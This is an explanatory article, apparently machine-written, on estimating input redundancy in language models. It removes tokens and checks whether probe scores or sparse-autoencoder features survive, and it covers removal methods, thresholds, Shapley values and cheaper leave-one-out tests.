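# Estimating input redundancy by removing tokens and checking whether a model's internal representation survives

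## What does it mean for a text to support a representation redundantly?

As a language model processes a text, it computes long lists of numbers called internal activations. Researchers can often recover facts about the text from these numbers, such as that it is in French or that it concerns astronomy. Information that can be recovered this way is a *representation*. It may depend on one word, or on many words that each carry the same evidence. In a token-removal experiment, researchers find out which by removing parts of the text, running the model again and checking whether the representation is still there.

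### From tokens to a score

The experimenter removes *tokens*, the words or pieces of words into which a program splits the text before the model runs. The pieces need not mean anything. For example, a common tokenizer cuts "unhappiness" into "un", "h" and "appiness" (Keller and Eisenmann, 2026, *Understanding Large Language Models*). Each token then becomes a vector, a list of numbers that the model learned in training, and the vectors pass through a stack of layers.

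A layer does not overwrite the vector it receives. It computes an update and adds it on. The running total is the *residual stream*, and there is one for every token in the text; *Encoding and Propagation of Grammatical Number in Large Language Models* (2026) compares the streams to parallel rivers, with the layers' updates as tributaries. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of research on model internals, write the stream after layer ℓ as

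h_ℓ = h_0 + (Attn_1 + MLP_1) + … + (Attn_ℓ + MLP_ℓ)

where h_0 is the token's starting vector and each bracket holds what the two parts of one layer, attention and the multi-layer perceptron (MLP), have added.

The MLP works on each position separately. In a standard transformer, the design behind nearly all current language models, only attention carries information from one position to another (*Sightline*, 2026). Some hybrid models have another kind of layer that also does this. Each layer has several attention heads. At a given position, a head computes a weight for every position it can draw on, with the weights adding up to one, and uses them to take a weighted average of information from those positions. Keller and Eisenmann give the example of "bat", whose vector may begin with traces of both the animal and the sport and lose the trace of the animal if "baseball" appears earlier in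 the text.

In models that generate text from left to right, each token can attend only to itself and earlier tokens, so the last token is the only one whose vector can draw on the whole input. *Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models* (2026) treats the last position as the natural place to look for any computation that depends on the full text, and many experiments measure representations there. The *readout position* is the token position and layer at which an experimenter measures a representation. If it is at the last token, the other tokens can influence the measurement only through attention.

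Researchers have two common ways to turn the vector h at the readout position into a number. One is a *linear probe*, a simple classifier. They collect activations from texts with and without some property, then fit a vector w and a constant b so that w·h + b is high when the property is present and low when it is absent. A further function usually maps the result to the range from 0 to 1.

Abdelwahab, Collins and colleagues (2026), in *What are They Thinking?*, trained such probes for ambition, envy, democracy and investigation. They used pairs of similarly structured sentences, such as "I aim to reach a million followers this year" and a sentence about followers that expressed no ambition. They fed stories to Llama-3-8B, an open model from Meta with 32 layers, and computed the probe's output after every word, counting anything above 0.5 as presence of the concept. In the passage they show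 from layer 13, the ambition probe rose above 0.5 when new words implied ambition and fell back once the story moved on. Probe accuracy was close to chance (50%) at the model's input, before any layer had run, and well above chance after that. That fits the account of attention above, since the last token's starting vector contains nothing about the words before it.

The other way is a *sparse autoencoder* (SAE), a small second network that rebuilds each activation as a sum of a few directions from a large learned set:

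h ≈ z_1 d_1 + z_2 d_2 + z_3 d_3 + …

with most of the z's equal to zero on any given input, as *What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?* (2026) sets out. Each direction d is an *SAE feature*, and its coefficient z is the feature's activation. Nobody chooses the features in advance. Researchers look at the texts on which a feature is active and give it a name afterwards, whereas the person who trains a probe picks the concept first.

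The probe's output and the feature's activation can both serve as a *representation score*, a number that measures how strongly the representation is present, but neither shows which words produced it.

### Two texts with the same score

Consider two invented sentences.

> The student carried the book from the shelf to the window and read about galaxies.

> The astronomer turned the telescope from the galaxy to the nebula and photographed the supernova.

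In the first sentence, only "galaxies" reveals that the topic is astronomy. In the second, five words do, and a reader could identify the topic from any one of them. A probe for astronomy might still give both sentences a score of 0.95.

A score need not rise with the number of words that support it, partly because attention takes a weighted average. Suppose that a head at the final full stop attends to astronomy words, and that each such word has the same value vector v. In the first sentence, the head puts nearly all its weight on "galaxies", so its output is about v. In the second, it puts a weight of 0.2 on each of five words, and five times 0.2v is again v. Real models have many heads, and "telescope" and "nebula" will not have identical vectors, so actual scores would differ somewhat between the two sentences.

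Removing a word should distinguish the two cases. Without "galaxies", the first sentence is about a student and a book, so the score should drop sharply. The score for the second sentence should fall less when "nebula" is removed, because four astronomy words remain. The second sentence has *input redundancy*, which means that several parts of the text carry the same evidence for a representation. Redundancy is a matter of degree and depends on the model, readout position and score. For example, a human reader counts five supporting words in the second sentence, but a given probe might respond only to "galaxy" and "supernova", which would make the count for that probe two.

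A text can contain several relevant words without supporting a representation redundantly, because the words may work only in combination. *From Input to Output* (2026) describes an SAE feature that stayed at zero throughout a scan of single vocabulary tokens but became active for some of the same tokens once "Despite" was in the context. Neither piece of text was sufficient alone, so removing either one deactivates the feature. In the supernova sentence, any one of the five words is enough, so removing one barely affects the representation.

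Input redundancy also differs from *storage redundancy*, in which the model holds the same information in several positions, directions or components. Either can occur without the other, so the number of supporting words in the text doesn't determine the number of places where the model stores the information. If "galaxies" stood at the start of its sentence, attention could copy the topic into the vectors of all the words that follow, which would give one supporting word and many stored copies. Conversely, the five words of the second sentence might all contribute to a single direction at the last position. Models also tend to gather information about a multi-token name at its final token ("Wars" in "Star Wars"), as *Token Erasure as a Footprint of Implicit Vocabulary Items in LLMs* notes, so two input tokens can support information stored at one position.

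### Why the number of supporting tokens matters

Researchers name probes and features after concepts, but a probe or feature may not track the concept it is named for. *False Sense of Security* (2025) tested probes meant to detect malicious requests on harmless questions that contained alarming words, such as how to kill a Python process (stop a running program). The probes wrongly flagged 40 to 80% of them. Someone who had seen only the probes' accuracy on ordinary test data might have concluded that they detected harmful intent. Wang, Mallinar and colleagues (2026) point out in *Geometrically Disentangling Concept Learning from the Language Modeling Loss* that a probe can reach high accuracy by memorising which words go with which label. To correct for this, researchers usually run a control task, in which they assign random labels to word types, train a second probe on those labels, and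 subtract its score from the real probe's. This discounts memorisation on average over a dataset, but it doesn't show how many words the score depends on in any one text.

SAE features raise the same doubt. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?* (2026) measured how much of each top-ranked feature's total activation fell on the 30 tokens that activated it most. Depending on the model, layer and dataset, between 30% and 78% of the features had more than half of their activation on those 30 tokens. Such a feature seems to respond to a list of words more than to a concept. But the measurement covers a whole corpus, so it doesn't show whether a single passage contains one of those words or several.

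Some features are tied to single tokens, and *Are Single-Token Sparse Autoencoder Features Causally Necessary?* (2026) studies them as a separate class. At the other extreme, *Beyond Token Scale* (2026) computes one activation for an entire 128-token passage and instructs the language model that labels the features to summarise topic, domain or style rather than search for a trigger token. Most probes and features presumably fall somewhere in between, and their labels alone don't show where.

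There is decent evidence that some probes draw on more than vocabulary. In *Structured but Silent*, Choo, Song and colleagues (2026) trained linear probes on four open models to predict what a user's request would require, such as whether the answer had to come from an outside source. They then wrote 220 requests with misleading wording. One mentioned a report titled "Current Stock", which suggests a need to look up live inventory, but the request itself gave the number of cables. On this set, the probes beat the best of several classifiers built on word counts or sentence embeddings by about 20 to 24 percentage points, even though those classifiers were trained on the same requests. This comparison doesn't establish whether a typical request has only one phrase that indicates what it requires or several that would each be enough. Testing that requires removing the phrases.

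The number of tokens supporting a representation also affects what happens when one of them is replaced. If there is only one, replacing it should change what the model represents. If five tokens each suffice, replacing one will change almost nothing, but that doesn't show the token was irrelevant. In the question about the Python process, swapping "kill" for "stop" would presumably clear the false alarm if "kill" were the only evidence. But *False Sense of Security* also found that the probes had learned patterns of instruction, meaning the way a request is phrased, and these might keep the score high even after "kill" is replaced.

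Redundancy here concerns the model's representation, not its answer. Barez and colleagues stress that a probe can detect information that later layers never use. An edit that eliminates a representation score may therefore leave the output unchanged.

### A method without a settled name

Token-removal experiments of this kind do not seem to be called "redundancy probes", though the name would be a natural one. Searches of preprints and the web found no paper that uses the term in this sense, but the preprint search could not match the exact phrase and may have missed one.

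The closest related work found is *Beyond Intermediate States* (2025), which studies models that take images as well as text. These models split an image into visual tokens. To find tokens the model can do without, the experiments give it either a single visual token or all but one. The results form a reference list, which the method uses to "probe the redundancy" of the tokens in new images. The procedure is similar to the one described here, but "redundant" has a nearly opposite meaning. In that work, a visual token is redundant if it has no recognisable content and hardly affects the overall information in the image. "Nebula" in the example above is informative, but it is redundant because other words carry the same information.

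Work on making models more efficient mostly uses redundancy in this other sense, to mean tokens that can be discarded. *What Do Visual Tokens Really Encode?* uses a probing tool, EmbedLens, and identifies visual tokens that can be removed without hurting performance. *Do We Need Distinct Representations for Every Speech Token?* (2026) drops audio tokens at different depths of a speech model and finds that from layer 25 on, keeping about a quarter of them leaves the word error rate near its normal level. This experiment measures the model's output and does not test any particular representation.

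An older near-namesake concerns storage. *When Does Syntax Mediate Neural Language Model Performance?* (2022) introduced "dropout probes" after finding that models encode grammatical structure more than once within a single token's vector. The test split the 768 numbers of the vector Z into halves Z_1 and Z_2 and compared how much information each carried about a syntactic property D:

I(Z, D) < I(Z_1, D) + I(Z_2, D)

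Here I stands for mutual information, a measure of how much one quantity reveals about another. If the amounts of information in the two halves add up to more than the amount in the whole vector, some of the information must be in both halves, and the sum has counted it twice. The same reasoning could apply to two words in a text, but the paper does not apply it that way.

No single literature covers this method, so an account of it has to draw on several. Input attribution provides ways to score how much each part of a text contributes to a result. Work on sufficient subsets looks for small parts of an input that preserve the result on their own. SAE studies provide many of the measurements, and information theory provides definitions of evidence that two sources share.

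## How is a token-removal experiment on an internal representation run?

The result of a token-removal experiment depends on how the experimenter removes the token and measures whether the representation survives. The following example applies a probe for cooking to one sentence. The scores are invented.

> The chef chopped onions, simmered the sauce and salted the soup.

### From a sentence to a list of drops

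The steps, in order, are these:

1. Choose a representation and a readout position. Here the representation is the topic of cooking, and the readout position is the final full stop at a middle layer.
2. Define the representation score s(x) for a text x. Here it is the probe's raw output, w·h + b.
3. Run the probe on texts that lack the property, and set a threshold that nearly all of them fall below. Suppose that 99% of 1,000 texts on other subjects score below 2.0, and take 2.0 as the threshold.
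4. Choose a way to remove tokens, such as putting a padding token in their place.
5. Run the model on the full text, then once more for each token i with only that token removed. Call the shortened text x∖i.
6. Record each drop, Δ_i = s(x) − s(x∖i).
7. Check for *survival*: the representation survives a removal if s(x∖i) is at or above the threshold.

This is a *leave-one-out test*. For the four nouns in the cooking sentence, it might give these results:

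| Word removed | Score | Drop | Survives? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| none | 4.0 | | |
| chef | 3.8 | 0.2 | yes |
| onions | 3.7 | 0.3 | yes |
| sauce | 3.8 | 0.2 | yes |
| soup | 3.7 | 0.3 | yes |

No single noun is necessary for the representation. Each run removes one noun and keeps the other three, so the table doesn't show what would happen if several were removed together.

The probe's raw output suits this purpose better than the version squeezed into the range from 0 to 1, because squeezing shrinks the differences between high values. With the usual logistic function, 4.0 and 3.7 become 0.982 and 0.976.

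Some experimenters use a relative threshold instead of one taken from texts without the property. *N2G* (Foote, Nanda and colleagues, 2023) describes a tool that finds which contexts activate a single neuron. It shortens a text and accepts the result if the neuron keeps at least half of its original activation. In the cooking example the two rules happen to agree, since half of 4.0 is 2.0. But a text whose score fell from 10 to 4 would fail the relative rule while still scoring far above ordinary non-cooking texts. A text whose score fell from 2.4 to 1.3 would pass, even though many non-cooking texts might score that high.

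The same tool also measures drops as a proportion. The importance of token k is

I_k = 1 − a_masked / a

where a is the neuron's activation in the full text and a_masked its activation with a padding token in place of token k. (*Neuron to Graph* (2023), a later account, prints the fraction upside down, apparently by mistake, since its explanation fits the original formula.) For "onions" the result would be 1 − 3.7/4.0, or 0.075. A proportion makes sense for a quantity with a natural zero, such as an SAE feature's activation. A probe's zero depends on the constant b, so plain differences are safer there.

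Researchers applied this procedure to model outputs well before they applied it to activations. In *Understanding Neural Networks through Representation Erasure*, Li, Monroe and Jurafsky (2016) erased words from film reviews and recorded the relative change in the log-likelihood that a network gave to the correct sentiment. They also erased hidden units and single dimensions of word vectors, hence the name *representation erasure*, but they still measured the effect on the output. Some words had negative importance: the network did better without them. One was "bonehead" in a strongly positive review that called a film "the smartest bonehead comedy of the summer". A representation score can also rise after a removal, so the sign of each change is worth recording.

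### Removing the token at the readout position

Suppose the experimenter had read the cooking score at "soup" instead of at the full stop. Deleting "soup" would remove the position where the score is read. Replacing it with a padding token would keep the position, but any change in the score would mix the effect of losing a cooking word with the effect of reading the score at a different token.

The simplest solution is to read the representation at a token that stays in every version of the text and has little content, like the full stop. Foote and colleagues read at the token where the neuron is most active and always keep that token while they prune the rest. *Tracing the Evidence* (2026) never removes chat-template tokens, the fixed markers that surround a user's message. The last such marker before the model's answer would be a convenient place to read, since it comes after the whole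 message.

Sometimes the representation belongs to a particular word, as the grammatical number of a noun does, and the experimenter has to read there. Wu, Chen and colleagues (2020), in *Perturbed Masking*, found a way to do this with BERT, a model that reads text in both directions and learned by guessing words hidden behind a mask token. They first mask the readout word i and record its vector H_i. Then they mask a context word j as well and measure how far the vector moves:

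f(i, j) = d( H_i(x∖i), H_i(x∖{i, j}) )

where d is a distance. Both texts have a mask at the readout position, so the difference comes from word j alone. The price is that the baseline is no longer the original text. For the cooking probe, s(x∖soup) would replace s(x) as the starting score.

Blocking attention to the readout token, "soup", stops other positions from using it but doesn't solve the problem, because the word's starting vector is still in its own residual stream. In a model that reads from left to right, tokens after the readout position can't affect the measurement, so they don't need to be tested. If the experimenter deletes an earlier token, the readout token moves one place earlier, so the code has to follow the token rather than its old position number.

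### What each way of removing a token changes

Deleting a token shifts the position of every later token and puts words that were apart next to each other. *An Attention Matrix for Every Decision* (2022) gives an example in which "metric" attends to "amazing" with a weight of 0.07. Deleting the word "is" raises that weight to 0.12, while replacing it with a token for unknown words raises it only to 0.08. Deletion can also make a sentence ungrammatical, as when removing "onions" leaves "The chef chopped, simmered the sauce". Amara, Sevastjanova and El-Assady (2025), in *Concept-Level Explainability for Auditing & Steering LLM Responses*, warn that such omissions often make a model's generated text unstable.

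Replacing a token with a filler (a mask, padding or unknown-word token) preserves the input's length and the other tokens' positions, but the model still processes the filler as input. BERT may respond to a mask by predicting the missing word, so *An Attention Matrix for Every Decision* prefers the unknown-word token. Other fillers are attention sinks, tokens that draw a lot of attention whatever the text is about. *Jacobian Scopes* (2026) therefore avoids the tokens that mark the beginning or end of a text, although the padding token it uses for Qwen models is also their end-of-text token.

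Fillers are best inserted after the tokenizer has split the text, because inserting them earlier can change how the remaining text is split. In *Recovery Rates Are Not Comparable Across Transcription Factors* (2026), which used DNA models, replacing letters with N, the symbol for an unknown nucleotide, changed how one model's tokenizer grouped the remaining letters. Replacing 20 to 50 letters gave the sequence 1.28 to 1.67 times as many tokens, so the measured effect combined lost evidence with a new segmentation. The experiment also needs a rule for words that span several tokens. Wu and colleagues mask every piece, which preserves the sequence length, while *Morphosyntactic probing of multilingual BERT models* (2023) uses one mask for the whole word, which shortens the sequence.

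Replacing the word with another real word keeps the grammar but adds the new word's meaning. Amara and colleagues try neutral replacements written by a language model and antonyms from a lexical database. Antonyms make sense for sentiment because they reverse it, but they would be a poor choice for a topic probe, since "cold" is as much a weather word as "hot".

Kim, Yi and colleagues (2020), in *Interpretation of NLP models through input marginalization*, avoid choosing a single substitute. They average over many, weighting each by how likely it is in that place. With a representation score, this would be

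s(x∖i) = Σ_v p(v | rest of the text) · s(x with v in place of token i)

This method measures what a token adds beyond what the context already predicts, so it can make a token look redundant even when the probe relies on it. The most likely words after "The chef chopped" are foods, so the average would stay high even if "onions" were the only word that the probe relied on. The method is also slow. *The Out-of-Distribution Problem in Explainability and Search Methods for Feature Importance Explanations* (2021) found an approximate version more than ten times slower than the other ways of removing a token.

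The last option leaves the token in the text and blocks attention to it. *Attention Consistency for LLMs Explanation* (2025) does this by changing the attention mask so that no position can attend to the removed token. Liaw, Mehta and colleagues (2026), in *Sketching Language Models for Context Attribution*, write out the arithmetic. At position t, an attention head computes

o_t = Σ_j m_j exp(a_tj) u_j / Σ_j m_j exp(a_tj)

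where j runs over the positions that t can draw on, a_tj measures how well positions t and j match, u_j is the value vector at j, and m_j is 1 for a token that stays and 0 for one that goes. A removed token disappears from both sums. If this happens in every head and layer, the other tokens get the same vectors as they would after deletion, except that they keep their original positions. At least one position must stay open, or the denominator is zero.

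The block has to cover every later position, including those between the removed token and the readout token. *How VLMs Plan What's Next* (2026) demonstrates this in a model that answers questions about images. Information from a word that names a shape has to reach a colon later in the prompt. When the experimenters blocked only the colon's attention to that word, the model kept its answer in 99.7% of cases. When they blocked only the tokens in between, it kept its answer in 90.6%. The information could reach the colon directly or through the tokens in between, so blocking only the direct route did not test whether the model needed the word.

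Blocking also redistributes attention, as *Cultural Binding Heads in Language Models* (2026) notes for experiments that cut a single link between two words. In the astronomy example from the previous section, a head gave a weight of 0.2 to each of five words with the same value vector v. If the experimenter blocks "nebula" and the other match scores stay the same, the remaining four words get 0.25 each, and the head's output is still v.

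*Quantifying Context Mixing in Transformers* (2023) introduced *value zeroing* to avoid this shift. The method sets one token's value vector to zero, keeps all the attention weights unchanged, and measures how far the vector at the target position moves. In the astronomy example, the weights would stay at 0.2 and the output would fall to 0.8v, so value zeroing detects a contribution from "nebula" that blocking does not. The results differ because value zeroing measures how much the token supplied in the original run, while blocking tests whether the other tokens can make up for its absence. Blocking is the relevant test for input redundancy.

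The 2023 paper tested value zeroing on sentences in which only one word determines the correct answer, such as "museums" when the model must choose between "this" and "these". At every layer of BERT, value zeroing assigned a larger share of its total score to that word than the other methods did. Raw attention weights did worse than random numbers. But value zeroing works on one layer at a time, so other positions keep what they picked up from the token in earlier layers, and the method can't replace a removal that runs through the whole model.

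The choice of removal method seems to matter little when attribution methods are compared on averages over many texts. *SyntaxShap* (2024) compared removing attention with substituting random tokens and found little difference for Mistral 7B and a slight one for GPT-2. *Jacobian Scopes* switched from zeroed embeddings to padding tokens, and its own methods still came first or tied for first in all 12 combinations of model and dataset. But a single text whose score is near the threshold could still pass under one kind of removal and fail under another. *Probabilistic Attribution For Large Language Models* (2026) advises comparing results only under identical perturbations. *Rethinking Attention-Model Explainability through Faithfulness Violation Test* (2022) averages over deletion, attention masking and mask tokens, which gives a steadier number but hides any disagreement among them.

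For a left-to-right model, the best default is probably to block attention to the removed tokens at every layer, since this keeps the other tokens and their positions the same. Repeating the test with neutral replacement words would show whether the result depends on how the tokens are removed.

### Probe score, feature activation and cosine similarity

A probe's score measures the activation vector along one direction, w. The score changes smoothly, so it drops only partway when removing tokens weakens the representation without eliminating it.

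An SAE feature's activation is usually exactly zero unless the evidence for its concept passes a threshold, so it can drop to zero while a probe for the same concept still detects something. It can also be zero for a reason unrelated to this threshold. *A is for Absorption* (2024) describes features that seem to track a property but fail to activate in some apparently arbitrary cases. According to *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity* (2025), this can happen when a more specific feature activates instead. For example, a "math" feature may stay at zero on a text about algebra because an "algebra" feature is active. Removing the word that activated the specific feature could therefore turn the general one on.

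Cosine similarity compares the whole activation vector before and after the removal. It is 1 if the two vectors point the same way and 0 if they are at right angles. It is popular because it needs no probe or choice of concept. *Tokenized SAEs* (2025) uses it to compare hidden states in GPT-2 small with those computed from only the last few tokens. *How Language Models Prioritize Contextual Grammatical Cues?* (2024) uses cosine distance with value zeroing to find which words shape the representation of a target word. However, cosine similarity can badly overstate or understate how well one particular representation survives.

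Take an invented activation with just two numbers, (10, 4). The first number has nothing to do with cooking, and the second is the probe score, with a threshold of 2.0 as before. Suppose that an SAE feature also reads the second number but outputs zero unless it is above 3.0. Three possible results of a removal would look like this:

| Activation vector | Probe score | Feature activation | Cosine similarity to original |
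| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| (10, 4), the full text | 4.0 | 4.0 | 1.00 |
| (10, 2.5) | 2.5 | 0 | 0.99 |
| (10, 1) | 1.0 | 0 | 0.96 |
| (2, 4) | 4.0 | 4.0 | 0.75 |

With (10, 2.5), the representation survives according to the probe but not according to the feature. With (10, 1), it is lost according to both, yet the cosine similarity is 0.96. With (2, 4), the cosine similarity is much lower, although the cooking score is unchanged.

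Real vectors have thousands of numbers, and most of what they hold may be unrelated to the representation under study. *Incorporating Residual and Normalization Layers into Analysis of Masked Language Models* (2021) measured how much of the attention step's output comes from other positions rather than from the token's own vector, and found that the share was considerably below half in the models it studied. A full stop's vector might therefore mostly represent the full stop itself, and its cosine similarity would stay high whatever happens to the words before it.

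Even without a probe, the choice of distance affects the findings. Wu and colleagues tried two versions of d in their BERT experiments: the Euclidean distance between the vectors and the change in the probability of the masked word. They used each with the same parsing algorithm to reconstruct the grammatical structure of sentences from a standard set. Euclidean distance attached 58.6% of words correctly, and the change in probability attached 52.7%.

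Some studies report survival for a whole dataset. *Morphosyntactic probing of multilingual BERT models* masks words and measures the relative loss of probe accuracy, so an effect of 50% means accuracy has halved. This is useful for comparing languages or grammatical categories, but average accuracy can stay the same while the representation disappears from some texts and appears in others. The probe score is the best of these measures for finding out what supports a representation in one text, and the SAE feature can serve as a check if a suitable one exists.

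### Reducing the cost of n + 1 runs

A leave-one-out test on n tokens runs the model n + 1 times, once on the full text and once for each removal. The cooking sentence has 11 words, a comma and a full stop. If each is one token and the full stop is the readout, leaving 12 to remove, the test needs only 13 runs, which is trivial. A document of 10,000 tokens needs about 10,000 runs, each on a long text.

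Work on cheaper leave-one-out tests has mostly concerned outputs. Liu, Kandpal and Raffel (2024), in *AttriBoT*, wanted to know which parts of a document had led a model to its answer. They divided the document C into sources, such as sentences, and defined the effect of source i on a response R to a question Q as

τ_i = log p(R | Q, C) − log p(R | Q, C without source i)

This is the same subtraction as Δ_i, with the log-probability of a fixed response as the score. They combined several shortcuts, some of which carry over to activations better than others.

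In a left-to-right model, caching saves about half of the computation. Removing the 500th token can't affect anything at the first 499 positions, so the experimenter can store the attention keys and values for those positions and reuse them. The results are the same apart from rounding, and caching works equally well for activations and outputs. When the target is an activation rather than an output, the run can also stop at the readout layer. With a probe at layer 13 of a 32-layer model, this skips more than half of the layers.

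Another shortcut is to remove whole paragraphs first, then test individual sentences only in the paragraphs with the largest effects, perhaps the top two of ten. Liu and colleagues justify this by observing that the effect of removing a paragraph is close to the sum of the effects of removing its sentences individually (a correlation of 0.97 on a question-answering dataset). Redundant text breaks that assumption. If two paragraphs each establish that a document is about cooking, removing either one may barely change the score, and the method could discard both as irrelevant.

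They also used a small model in place of a large one, such as an 8-billion-parameter model for its 70-billion-parameter relative. Any model can assign a probability to a given response, so the two are easy to compare. Activations don't transfer this way because the small model's vectors have a different length and different directions. The small model would need its own probe or SAE, and a token that affects its cooking probe might not affect the large model's. The full set of shortcuts could make leave-one-out tests 300 or more times faster. For a probe, only caching and early stopping save time without further assumptions.

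Liaw and colleagues take a more mathematical route in their paper of November 2026. They replace removal with a dial for each token, u_i, which runs from 0 (the token is fully present) to 1 (no position attends to it). The measurement becomes a smooth function f(u), and the score after removing token i is f with u_i = 1 and every other dial at 0. They approximate it with a Taylor series around the full text:

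f(token i removed) ≈ f(0) + ∂f/∂u_i + T_ii + …

where T_ii is the second-order term for token i, and the dots stand for higher orders. One forward pass gives f(0), and one backward pass gives the first-order term for all n tokens at once. The second-order terms form an n × n table T, which is too expensive to compute in full when n is large, but only its diagonal matters here.

To estimate the diagonal, the algorithm draws a random complex number g_j for every token and computes the sum Σ_j T_ij g_j for all i in a single pass. It then multiplies the i-th sum by the complex conjugate of g_i. Over many draws, the product of g_j and the conjugate of g_i averages to 0 when j and i are different and to 1 when they are the same, so only T_ii remains. Higher-order terms work similarly. Finally, the algorithm reruns the model to get exact values for the tokens with the least reliable estimates.

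The number of model calls grows roughly in proportion to 1/ε, where ε is the permitted error, and does not grow with the length of the text. This guarantee depends on *stability*, which means that the terms of the series shrink quickly enough from one order to the next. The constants are also large. With ε at 1/16 and a 1% chance of failure, the settings in the proof come to about 19,500 calls, so below that length the guarantee offers no saving over removing every token in turn. (Each call also costs more than an ordinary run.)

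In practice, far fewer calls may be enough. The paper's experiment ran Llama-3.2-1B on a prompt of 12 short passages, one containing the answer to a question. It measured that passage's effect exactly and estimated the effects of the other 11 from eight random draws per trial. The series did shrink over the four orders measured, but the experiment used only one prompt. Liaw and colleagues call their experiments "extremely minimal" and acknowledge that 12 direct removals might have been faster.

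The algorithm accepts any measurement that yields a single number, so f could be a probe score at a chosen layer instead of the log-probability of a response. An SAE feature is harder to use because its cutoff puts a kink in f, which the method needs to be smooth. Using the feature's value before the cutoff would avoid this. Small errors would hardly matter in the cooking example, where every score stays at least 1.7 above the threshold, and the experimenter could rerun any borderline case exactly. The experiment measured only the log-probability of one response, so it remains to be tested whether probe scores and feature values are stable in the required sense.

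## Why can every single-token removal show no effect?

In the cooking example, removing any one noun lowered the score by at most 0.3. Such small drops could mean that the nouns don't matter, because the probe responds to something else in the sentence, such as the verbs. They could also mean that the nouns matter a great deal, but when one is missing, the other three are enough to keep the score high.

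Removing all four nouns at once distinguishes the two cases. Suppose the score falls from 4.0 to 0.3, well below the threshold of 2.0. The joint drop is 3.7, while the four single drops add up to only 1.0. The nouns together account for nearly the whole score, and removing them one at a time hid most of their effect. If they had been irrelevant, the score would have stayed near 4.0.

A zero drop can have more than one cause. *How Context Attribution Handles What the Model Already Knows* (2026) describes a rule that attributes a model's answer to knowledge from training, rather than to the supplied text, if no part of the text has a positive leave-one-out score. But a text that states the answer twice could produce the same scores.

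In *One Fact, Many Places*, Yuan, Yao and colleagues (2026) measured how often long documents repeat the fact needed to answer a question. For example, one survey report gives the figure 92% in both a chart and a sentence on page 7, and again in both on page 34. In a sample of 154 questions, about one in five relied on a fact that also appeared outside the location listed as its source. For a separate set of questions, they gave four models six pages each and masked the listed source. The models kept 76 to 94% of their correct answers when the pages contained another copy of the fact, and 11 to 33% when they didn't.

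They then masked every known copy, and survival fell to between 20 and 53%. For 41 to 56% of the correct answers, masking the listed source had no effect but masking all the copies made the answer wrong. These percentages come from only 25 to 32 questions per model and measure answers rather than internal representations. As Yuan and colleagues point out, the single removal correctly shows that the listed source was unnecessary. But it would be a mistake to conclude from this that the answer didn't depend on the fact.

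### OR and AND with two tokens

The simplest case has two tokens, A and B, with the rest of the text held fixed. The score is 1 if the representation is present and 0 if it is absent. The tokens can combine by OR, where either one is enough for the representation to be present, or by AND, where both are required.

| Tokens kept | Score under OR | Score under AND |
| --- | --- | --- |
| neither | 0 | 0 |
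| A only | 1 | 0 |
| B only | 1 | 0 |
| A and B | 1 | 1 |

A leave-one-out test compares the last row, where both tokens are present, with the two rows above it, where one is missing. Under OR, removing A or B alone leaves the score at 1, so both drops are 0. Under AND, both drops are 1.

The *Shapley value*, from game theory, divides a joint result among the players who produced it. To apply it to tokens, we start with none, add them one at a time, and record how much each raises the score. A token's Shapley value is its average contribution over all possible orders. Under OR, A raises the score by 1 if it is added first and by 0 if it is added second, so its value is 1/2. Under AND, these amounts are reversed, so its value is also 1/2.

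The *interaction* measures how far the joint effect differs from the sum of the separate effects. With v for the score,

I = v(A and B) − v(A only) − v(B only) + v(neither)

This gives 1 − 1 − 1 + 0 = −1 for OR and 1 − 0 − 0 + 0 = +1 for AND. The next table adds two cases, one where each token contributes 1/2 regardless of the other, and one where the score is always 1, so neither token has an effect.

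| | OR | AND | Each adds 1/2 | Neither matters |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Drop when one token is removed | 0 | 1 | 1/2 | 0 |
| Drop when both are removed | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Shapley value of each token | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 0 |
| Interaction | −1 | +1 | 0 | 0 |

Leave-one-out can't tell redundant tokens from irrelevant ones. Shapley values can, but they are the same whether the tokens combine by OR, AND or simple addition. Distinguishing those three cases requires measuring the interaction between tokens, or comparing the drop from removing each token alone with the drop from removing them together.

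*Semantic Cooperative Games for Contribution Attribution in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) has an example with three roles in a team of language-model agents. The reference attribution gave them 3, 11 and 0 points, while leave-one-out gave them 0, 8 and 0. Leave-one-out scored the first role the same as the third, even though only the first had contributed.

Methods that average over many removals tend to divide the credit among copies, as the Shapley value does. Yuan and colleagues tested ContextCite, which removes random sets of passages and fits a linear model to the results. When the input contained copies of a fact, the listed source scored about a third as much as in questions without copies. All the copies together scored about as much as a single source normally would.

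With two tokens, the sum of the single drops equals the joint drop plus the interaction. For OR this is 0 = 1 − 1, and for AND it is 2 = 1 + 1. In the cooking example, the sum is 2.7 less than the joint drop, which indicates redundancy overall. With more than two tokens, redundancy in one place can cancel out joint dependence in another. A text with one OR pair and one AND pair, each worth 1 point, has single drops of 0, 0, 1 and 1, which add up to the joint drop of 2 even though half of the evidence is redundant. Liu and colleagues found that the effects of paragraphs closely matched the summed effects of their sentences, but because of this cancellation, the match is only weak evidence against redundancy in any particular paragraph.

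### Saturation and low thresholds

The way the experimenter scores a representation can produce the same pattern as OR. Suppose a probe's raw output is −2 without any of four words and rises by 3 for each word present. The full text scores 10, removing one word gives 7, and removing all four gives −2. The four single-word drops add up to 12, which equals the drop from removing all four together, so the words do not interact in the raw output.

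The logistic function maps 10 to 0.99995, 7 to 0.9991 and −2 to 0.12. Removing one word therefore lowers the output by less than 0.001, while removing the words together lowers it by 0.88. The words look almost perfectly redundant only because of the logistic function.

Raw output can also saturate if the model's own computation levels off, as it did for the attention head in the astronomy example. This saturation is a real property of the representation, and the words are redundant for the head.

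A threshold far below the full score can also hide the effect of single removals. Suppose four words each add 1.0 to a score that starts at zero. With a threshold of 1.0, any one word is enough, as under OR. With a threshold of 3.5, the representation survives only if all four remain, as under AND. With a threshold of 2.0, it survives the removal of any one or two words, yet no word is enough on its own. Survival after each single removal therefore doesn't show that any token suffices alone. Testing that requires keeping one token or a small group and removing the rest. Reporting the raw score drops alongside the pass-or-fail results would at least show whether the threshold causes the pattern.

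### RISE and repeated context

In *Context Dependence and Reliability in Autoregressive Language Models*, Sengupta, Pandey and colleagues (2026) tested how attribution methods handle deliberate repetition. They split prompts into units, such as an instruction, a retrieved passage or the question. Most of the experiments used GPT-2, a small model from 2019, and questions from SQuAD, a reading-comprehension dataset. To create redundancy, they duplicated units, paraphrased them, or reordered them and added overlapping passages. They compared attributions only when the model's output stayed the same.

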